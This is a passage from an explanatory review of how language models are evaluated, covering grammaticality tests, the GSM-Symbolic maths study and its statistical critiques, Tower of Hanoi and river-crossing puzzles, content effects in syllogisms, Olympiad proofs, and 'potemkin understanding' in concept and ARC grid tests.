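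Their main objection is that people judged each sentence by itself, while the probability measure compares two. They argue that if probabilities reflect grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, which is about what the davinci models had scored on direct questions.

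A probability cut-off would be a poor way to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, even for a model with perfect grammar. Each additional word lowers a sentence's probability, and rare words lower it further, so a long grammatical sentence will usually be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive this result from a simple theory of how people produce text, and confirm it with 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The failure of a cut-off therefore isn't evidence that a model lacks grammar. A minimal pair works better because its two sentences have nearly the same words, length and meaning.

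Leivada and colleagues are right, though, that choosing between two sentences is a different task from judging one. Hu and colleagues compared models that chose between paired sentences with people who judged sentences one at a time. A fairer comparison gives both the same pairs, as a large test called BLiMP does. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that GPT-2 scored 81.5% on BLiMP, compared with an estimated 88.6% for an individual person. GPT-2 was clearly sensitive to grammar but had not reached the human level.

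The second objection is that human judgments and model probabilities are different kinds of data. Leivada and colleagues point out that Hu made much the same point in earlier work. The correlations between model probabilities and people's answers partly meet this objection, because two measures can differ in kind and still vary together.

The third concerns how Hu and colleagues marked the models' answers. They counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as correct because it contained the letter C. No one would accept that answer from a person. This marking casts some doubt on the scores from direct questions, but it doesn't affect the probability results, which involved no answers to mark.

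Dentella and colleagues also worry, more generally, that if defenders can dismiss any failed test as unsuitable for models, the claim that models know grammar becomes impossible to disprove. That would be true if the probability measure always favoured the models, but the same kind of measure showed GPT-2 failing on "holds" and the davinci models struggling with centre embedding.

### Why the question is harder for small models

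*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares this dispute to one about children. Auxiliary demands, such as having to understand the question, tend to affect younger children more, so Hu and Frank expected these demands to affect less capable models more as well.

The researchers tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models generally did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they assigned to two sentences than when they were asked which sentence was more grammatical, and the gap tended to shrink as models got larger. Two of the five model families didn't follow this pattern, and their models scored close to chance on direct questions at every size tested.

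The clearest demonstration uses word prediction rather than grammar. Hu and Frank gave models a passage without its last word. They either let the model continue the passage or first asked, "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" Models are trained to predict the next word, yet they usually gave the right word a lower probability when asked for it explicitly, so the question itself must have made their predictions worse.

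Training had a similar effect to size. Hu and Frank tested one model at ten stages of training. Its word predictions stopped improving early when they measured probabilities directly, but kept improving for longer when they asked the question. Someone who used only the question might conclude that the model learned to predict words much later than it did.

Reducing a test's auxiliary demands is different from simply making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still measures arithmetic, while word problems also require reading. Which demands are auxiliary depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to show whether a model can explain or correct someone's grammar, understanding a question about grammar is part of the ability being tested.

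### When direct questions work better

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on about 1,000 minimal pairs. Models with 70 billion or more parameters did better on direct questions than on probabilities, while smaller models showed the reverse. The low scores in Dentella and colleagues' study are therefore weak evidence about today's large models.

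The two measures still don't seem to draw on the same knowledge. Song and colleagues found that the measures agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25. Kappa is 0 if two measures agree no more often than chance, and 1 if they always agree. If each measure picks the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise this only to 86.5%. So a model can do well on both measures but make mostly different mistakes on each.

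Song and colleagues also tested whether models use their own probabilities when they answer. If so, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such difference. Linguists treat people's judgments as evidence of the knowledge they use when they speak, but this result suggests that one can't assume the same of models.

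Probabilities can also fail to reveal an ability. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested whether 17 recent models from Google and Alibaba understand stress. If someone asks, "Who did Phil give a book to?", a good answer is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR." It would be odd to reply, "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator." Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

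All 17 models gave the better answer a higher probability more often than chance would predict. The smaller ones did worse on direct questions, as in earlier studies. But the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family did much better when Pasternak asked them to choose between the two sentences. They also generally did better choosing between two sentences than saying yes or no to one, the format Dentella and colleagues had used.

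Pasternak suggests that models seldom write a word in capitals without a reason, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to detect. To test this, Pasternak marked the stress with random symbols, as in `$:#book#:$`, which a model would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell on both measures, but proportionally more for probabilities. This is fairly good evidence that the probability measure has an auxiliary demand too, since it measures how likely a model is to write something, which depends on style as well as grammar.

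Pasternak therefore compares probabilities to producing language and direct questions to comprehending it, and doubts that either is the single correct measure of what a model knows. This seems more useful than picking one. Probabilities are the more natural evidence of whether a model has learned the patterns of English well enough to write it, but its answers matter more if we want it to proofread an essay. With most commercial models, researchers have to rely on the answers because the companies don't give them access to the probabilities.

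## Word problems, long puzzles and syllogisms

A grammar test requires one judgment at a time, while a maths problem usually takes several steps. A model can get the problem right by working out the steps, which researchers often call reasoning, or by repeating those of a similar problem in its training data, which they often call pattern matching. Researchers at Apple tried to tell the two apart in one study of school problems and another of long puzzles, and many readers took the results as evidence that language models can't reason. In 2025, though, language models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

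### Changing a school problem

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems. Because it is public, models may have trained on the test questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave these to 25 models, along with eight solved examples.

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have?

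1. On Sunday he picks 2 × 44 = 88.
2. Altogether he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

If he picks x kiwis on Friday and y on Saturday, the answer is 3x + y, so 30 and 41 give 131. A solver who understands the problem should be able to solve any version, apart from arithmetic slips.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that sound relevant but aren't. In the kiwi problem, five of Sunday's kiwis were "a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

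Other versions added clauses that changed the answer. For example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. If there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, it costs $18.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | An irrelevant clause |
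|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New names and numbers had little effect on the strongest models' accuracy, but the irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models try to reproduce steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. On this view, a model subtracts the small kiwis because similar sentences in its training data usually called for subtraction.

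### How much of the drop was chance

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that Mirzadeh and colleagues had made too much of small differences. For example, Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 sets of questions were more than 12 points apart. But each set had only 100 questions. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the standard deviation of its score is:

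√(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points

Scores from 72% to 88% would then be unremarkable. The same formula explains why scores varied more on harder questions, since the standard deviation is largest when a model gets half the questions right.

When Ivanova and colleagues compared each model's score on the original questions with its average on the new ones, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Testing groups of models together gave weak evidence of an overall decline. But all 25 models did significantly worse on questions with irrelevant clauses.

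The new questions also tended to have larger numbers. In one template, a child has between 100 and 500 toys, while the original question had 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the arithmetic in this template correctly 82.1% of the time with the new range, and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The difference is 4.5 points, compared with a 5.9-point drop in the model's score on the whole test. Some of that drop may therefore have come from arithmetic mistakes, even where the model had chosen the right calculations.

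Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight. Four of those changes were no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. The causes seemed to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote code and let a computer do the sums, which suggests that its difficulty was arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for maths, the drop occurred only with the original prompt, and Długosz and colleagues could explain it only as reliance on learned patterns. So Mirzadeh and colleagues may have been right about some models. Neither reanalysis shows that the other models were unaffected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach significance.

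In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that changing the names in a question shouldn't matter to someone who understands it, so that person's chance of solving each version should be close to 100%. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed question after solving the original. Their reply is a good one, because new names don't make the sums harder. But they concede that people make careless mistakes too, and they tested no schoolchildren, so we can't tell how much less consistent the models were than children.

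### Irrelevant clauses that might be relevant

The effect of the irrelevant clauses is statistically solid, but it may be due more to the questions than to the models. People usually mention things for a reason, so a solver may assume that a number in a maths problem is there to be used. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this idea with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones. These lowered scores by about as much as Apple's had.

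GPT-5.5 then sorted the clauses by whether they could reasonably affect the answer. For example, it rejected one stating that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the player's total. It kept one stating that some of the boys in a group are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change how many children there are. On the 117 questions whose clauses it kept, the models' scores fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was significant.

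GPT-4o's recovery is the most informative result, because the version tested was current at the time of Apple's study. Better training can't explain why it did well on the filtered questions, so flaws in the unfiltered questions probably caused its earlier errors. But the filter was GPT-5.5, and if language models tend to misread the same clauses, it may have rejected the questions that would have exposed the weakness. Claude Opus also sorted the clauses and kept about three times as many, and the drops on those weren't significant either. A panel of people would be a better filter, and their answers would provide the missing human baseline.

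Ambiguity also can't explain every mistake in the original study. One question clearly asks what Liam should pay *now* for some school supplies, and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The harder problems in *GSM-Symbolic* had one or two extra clauses. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles that can be made much longer without changing their rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on the first of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

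With n discs, the solution goes like this:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller discs to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller discs on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 each repeat the whole solution for one fewer disc, so adding a disc doubles the number of moves and adds one. The totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n discs. Ten discs need 1,023 moves.

Reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek had to write out every move, and a single wrong move counted as failure. They did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs and in none with nine.

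Two other results seemed to count against the models. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started writing less reasoning, although they were well within their output limits. Including the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, though following a method should be easier than finding one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

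### How small errors add up

A model can fail long puzzles even if it almost never makes a mistake. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects an error. Its chance of completing ten discs without a mistake is:

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

| Discs | Moves | Flawless runs at 99.9% per move | Flawless runs at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
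| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically none |

In the last column, success falls from 73% to 8% when the puzzle grows by three discs, even though the model is equally accurate on each move. So a sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached the limit of what it can understand. Slips in carrying out the method would also explain why giving it to models didn't help. If they already knew it, reading it again would change little.

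However, these calculations don't fit all the results. With a constant error rate of 1% per move, a model would make its first mistake on a very long puzzle around move 100 on average, regardless of the number of discs. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but sometimes fewer than 50 with twelve, so it seems to have become less reliable per move on the larger puzzle. The calculations also don't explain why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they make these mistakes.

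Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random word choice was introducing errors into the long lists. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always give its most probable word, it still failed, and did so slightly earlier. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but errors can still add up because a model's most probable next move can be wrong.

If the trouble is a small error rate, checking each move should help a lot. Suppose five copies of a model vote on every move, each is right 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The vote fails only if at least three copies are wrong on the same move, which happens about once in 100 million moves. The twenty-disc puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the five copies would finish it without a mistake about 99% of the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that solved the twenty-disc puzzle by splitting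 it into single moves and using voting.

*LEAD* (2026) tests a similar approach in which the model sees only the current position and makes one move, so that earlier mistakes can't build up in its context. Success with such a system shows that the model can make individual moves very reliably, but the system, rather than the model, keeps the sequence on track.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

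The best-known reply to Apple's puzzle study is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying he intended "obvious satire". But the reply started a real argument about the Tower of Hanoi and identified a serious flaw in one of the study's other puzzles.

Lawsen argued that the models failed because the answers were too long. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so ten discs need about 10,000 tokens and twelve need about 41,000. The limit in Apple's study was 64,000 tokens, so a model would not exceed it until thirteen discs. Since the models failed at eight or nine, Lawsen suggested that they were stopping early to save space. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

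Running out of space may explain some unfinished answers, but it can't explain wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that with ten discs, the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, long before space became a problem. Other researchers also found that length wasn't the main obstacle. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models never ran out of room but still failed. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and it still failed consistently from about eight discs. Shorter answers don't stop errors from adding up, though, because every move in the sequence still has to be right.

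Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always got it right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they could state the method, and that listing the moves is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure whether they know it. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have memorised it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore reject programs as evidence, comparing a model that writes one to a student who uses software in an integration exam. They wanted to know whether models could carry out a long procedure themselves, and found that the models they tested could not.

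Their own evidence about following a method is weaker than it looks. To answer the objection that models already knew the Tower of Hanoi method, they repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, and again the method didn't help. But the method in that prompt was to try every legal move and go back after a dead end. It didn't specify which move to make, so following it was hardly easier than solving the puzzle.

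Lawsen identified a flaw in the river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's study used a three-person boat for larger groups. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that size, so the study gave models a zero for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues have since limited this puzzle to fewer than six pairs. They say their conclusion stands, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A small error rate per move can't account for this, since a model that was right on 99% of moves would complete all 11 about 90% of the time. Choosing a legal move is much harder in this puzzle than in the Tower of Hanoi.

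When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle sounds more impressive than it is. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time:

1. Pairs A and B cross, and pair A comes back.
2. Pairs A and C cross, and pair A comes back.
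3. They continue like this until everyone is across.

This takes 197 crossings, but each actor is always with their own agent, so there is nothing to work out after the first trip. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, very few sequences work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle takes, and a collapse on one puzzle doesn't show the point at which a model's reasoning fails in general.

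None of these studies compared the models with people writing out hundreds of moves by hand. Many people would probably lose their place well before move 1,023, and we wouldn't normally conclude from that that they couldn't reason.

### When beliefs interfere with logic

Psychologists have long studied how people fall short of perfect logic. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Whether the conclusion is actually true is a separate question. Compare these two arguments:

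- All dogs are animals. Some animals are pets. Therefore, some dogs are pets.
- All dogs are animals. Some animals are fish. Therefore, some dogs are fish.

Both arguments have the same invalid form, but the first is easier to accept because its conclusion is true. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured this effect in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). The last column shows what perfect logic would require.

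| Argument | People who accepted it | Perfect logic |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% | 100% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% | 100% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% | 0% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | 0% |

People accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. But validity also affected their judgments, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

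Content also matters in the selection task, a puzzle Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A, often with 4, and only about one in ten gets it right.

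The logic stays the same but the puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. Most people then see that they need to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave language models both kinds of problem. Like people, the models did better when the content was believable or realistic than when it was unrealistic or abstract. But in a later version of the study, people did much worse than large models on the selection task and made different mistakes.

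A content effect counts against the claim that a model can tell whether an argument is valid, but not necessarily against the claim that it reasons as people do. Perfect logic is a fair standard for the first claim, because whether a conclusion follows doesn't depend on who is judging. Someone who uses a model to check a legal argument needs it to be right even where people often make mistakes. The second claim should be tested by comparing the model with people, and a model that made the same mistakes as they do would resemble them more than one that matched the last column of the table.

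Content effects also make it harder to distinguish sharply between reasoning and pattern matching. Familiar content influences people's reasoning too, so its influence on a system doesn't show that the system can't reason. This weakens the inference from uneven scores to the conclusion that models only match patterns, whether the change is a new name in a school problem or an altered alphabet. But human content effects don't account for every mistake that models make. People's errors on syllogisms give us no reason to think they would subtract the small kiwis in the problem about Oliver.

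### What the Olympiad proofs refute

The Olympiad sets six new problems each year, and most of them ask for a proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

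These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. Olympiad problems do draw on familiar techniques, but these problems were new, so the models could not have copied the answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and these systems reason by that definition. If pattern matching can produce complete proofs for new problems this hard, a critic can no longer show that the models aren't reasoning by calling what they do very sophisticated pattern matching.

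AlphaProof's method also shows why errors needn't ruin a long piece of work. At 99.9% accuracy per line, the chance of writing 10,000 lines without a mistake would be about 0.005%. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so a system can discard them before building on them. Apple's puzzle test allowed no such outside checking. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools when the solution is already well known, but they accept that tools are valuable when finding it takes reasoning. Solving a new Olympiad problem does take reasoning.

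Some of the earlier claims still hold. Mirzadeh and colleagues were writing about the models of 2024, and stronger models' success in 2025 can't show that Phi-3-mini was reasoning about the kiwi problem. It also doesn't show that the stronger models would list 1,023 disc moves correctly without help. AlphaProof relied on Lean and on people who translated the problems into it. The 2025 models worked from the problems as the contestants saw them, so their results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

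The proofs are also weak evidence about whether models reason as people do. Lean accepts any valid proof, however the system found it, and a correct proof contains no errors to compare with the mistakes people make on syllogisms.

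## Defining a concept and applying it

A mistake can show whether an exam written for people also works for models, while a correct proof cannot. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to complete such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". It correctly answered no when asked whether those two words rhyme.

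Someone who could give that explanation would be unlikely to write that poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this mismatch "potemkin understanding", after the fake village fronts that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

### Why a short exam works for people

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of what someone could ask about a subject. It works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake. If a model misunderstands haiku in some way that no person does, the same question may miss it.

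Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise as follows:

- X is the set of all texts that bear on a concept, such as poems that may or may not be haiku.
- An interpretation is a function f that labels every text in X as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*.
- F is the set of interpretations that people actually have, including the mistaken ones.
- A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts such that any f in F that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\* itself.

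A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f\* on a keystone set but disagrees somewhere else.

Suppose people only ever have three ideas of what a haiku is, and a model has a fourth. The table shows which poems each would accept:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
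| Model | Yes | No | Yes |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set by itself, because both mistaken people accept it. The other two poems together form another keystone set, because the person who expects 5-8-5 misjudges the first and the person who accepts anything misjudges the second. A person who passes one set will also pass the other. The model passes the set containing only the 5-8-5 poem but fails the other set, so a teacher who used only the 5-8-5 poem would wrongly conclude that the model understood haiku.

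### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. Seven models had to define each concept and then use it in three ways:

- **Classify:** decide whether something is an example, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme.
- **Generate:** write an example that meets extra constraints.
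- **Edit:** change something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by filling in a missing part of a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table covers only the concepts that a model had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
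| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns of numbers differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate. Guessing would get half of the classification questions wrong, so doubling gives a model that guesses a score of 1. A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, criticizes the doubling for making the numbers look bigger. It then halves all three rates, although only the classification rate had been doubled.

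Some of these errors may come from the grading. The classification questions about biases used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists voted on whether the writer showed a particular bias, so the official answer could rest on a two-to-one vote. Six of the seven models did worst on these questions. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, got 41% of them wrong, compared with 9% in game theory, where the answers are much less open to dispute.

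The extra constraints are an auxiliary demand. A model might have to write a haiku about gratitude that contains the word "gravity" and no adjectives. In game theory, two models failed every generation task. One of the game theory constraints seems impossible to meet. It requires every payoff in a symmetric game to be different across both players, but two players who take the same action in such a game must get the same payoff. This constraint would affect at most 7 of the 224 generated examples, so it can't explain the overall result.

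### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who expects 5-8-5, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept. They then asked each model, in a separate conversation, whether what it had written was an example, so the test needed no outside grader.

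On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, which the study again doubles to give an "incoherence" score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%. DeepSeek-R1 did so only 2% of the time but had made many mistakes on the main tasks, so inconsistency explains little of its poor performance there. It may have had consistent misconceptions, or the graders may have marked some good answers as wrong.

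A second test started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model got one right, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. The models also had to put a subtle error into their answers and try to spot it later. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time.

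Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins because it misses cases where a model is wrong both times. But it is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some could be slips. Subtle errors are also hard for people to spot. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 altered definitions that fooled every model tested. One defined "conversational" without specifying that the conversation is between a user and a system. According to the paper, people would find such omissions difficult too.

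The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones still contradict themselves. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. On a scale of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. On the earlier scale, these scores are 0.11 and 0.33, and their average is 0.22, the same as in 2025. The concepts and prompts were different, so the exact match is a coincidence.

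A person or model can be consistently wrong, like the person who expects 5-8-5. On medical concepts, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes in a set that doctors had confirmed. Within a single model, though, the concepts it applied more consistently weren't more prone to error. The link between models is tentative because there were only ten, and it weakened a lot when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one of their twelve tests. A model that tends to say yes to everything could also look consistent, because it would approve whatever it had written.

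### A missing concept or a partial one

People can also define things they can't apply. As the forum post points out, students memorise definitions to pass exams. Most of us could probably recite the rules of a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a bad line of iambic pentameter. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes people wouldn't make, such as rhyming "out" with "soft", but they didn't give people the same tasks. The post's author also wants a human baseline, but doubts that people would do as badly as the models.

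The formal definition also treats slips differently in people and models. F contains people's misconceptions but not their slips, so someone who understands haiku but miscounts the syllables in one poem still counts as having the correct interpretation. A model that makes the same slip has an f that differs from f\*, so it counts as having potemkin understanding. The definition also assumes that a model has a single interpretation of a concept, but the tests of self-contradiction suggest that some models apply different interpretations in different tasks.

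Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, think "potemkin" is the wrong word for GPT-4o's poem, because a potemkin village has nothing behind its front, while GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise the bad rhyme. They suggest that several mechanisms in a model can contribute to an answer, and that the ones that produce a good explanation may not control how it applies the concept. The poem alone can't show whether GPT-4o had no suitable mechanism for rhyming, failed to use one, used it wrongly, or had one that others overrode. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly describe such understanding as "real but uneven".

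This seems a better description of GPT-4o than saying that it lacked the concept of rhyme, but it doesn't make the exam a valid test. People who can explain something can usually also do it, so a teacher can test one ability and infer the other. If a model can have one without the other, a tester has to check each ability that matters. Mancoridis and colleagues go further and say that their results invalidate existing benchmarks. That claim is too strong, because most of their evidence concerns exams that consist of a single definition. They did simulate longer exams by adding classification questions, but this helped only modestly.

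### One grid rule, five uses

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to ARC's grid puzzles. A model can't have memorised a definition of a new puzzle's rule, and a program can grade the answers. The table shows their five tests, using the one-row puzzle in which the rule is to keep the colour in the middle:

| Test | What the model has to do | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
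| Definition | Write a program that applies the rule | A program that returns the middle cell |
| Classification | Say which of five pairs follow the rule | 6 1 9 → 1 does, but 6 1 9 → 9 doesn't |
| Constrained generation | Make up a new pair | 7 2 4 → 2 |
| Editing | Repair a faulty pair | Change 3 5 8 → 8 to 3 5 8 → 5 |
| Inversion | Find an input that gives a certain output | For the output 4, the input 1 4 9 |

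Beger and colleagues tested models on the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which the models had probably trained on, and on 50 new puzzles they made by hand. They ran everything twice. A model passed a puzzle only if it passed all five tests.

| Model | Right grid, public puzzles | All five tests, public puzzles | Right grid, new puzzles | All five tests, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
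| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Kimi produced the fewest correct grids on the public puzzles but passed all five tests almost twice as often as MiniMax. Kimi would have ranked below MiniMax on the usual ARC score.

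The new puzzles may simply be harder. Beger and colleagues kept a puzzle if at least one colleague besides its author could solve it, and they didn't give people the five tests. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and turning off thinking entirely lowered Claude's score on the public puzzles from 37.6% to 21.8%. Some answers marked wrong in the classification test may also have followed a different rule that fits the examples.

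### The odds of passing five tests

Part of the drop from right grids to all five tests could come from having more to get right, as in Kosinski's theory-of-mind tasks. If a model passes each test on 85% of puzzles and its slips are unrelated, it will pass all five on only:

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, or 44%

If it instead grasps some rules completely and others not at all, it will pass all five on 85% of puzzles.

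GPT-5.4's pass rates on the five tests ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%. If its results on the tests were independent, it would be expected to pass all five on 34.0% of the public puzzles, the product of the five rates. It passed all five on 46.6%, and the other models also did better than independence would predict. Each model's passes on different tests tended to fall on the same puzzles, as one would expect if some puzzles are easier than others. But GPT-5.4 could have scored as high as 73.6%, its rate on the hardest test, if it had passed the other four tests on every puzzle where it passed that one.

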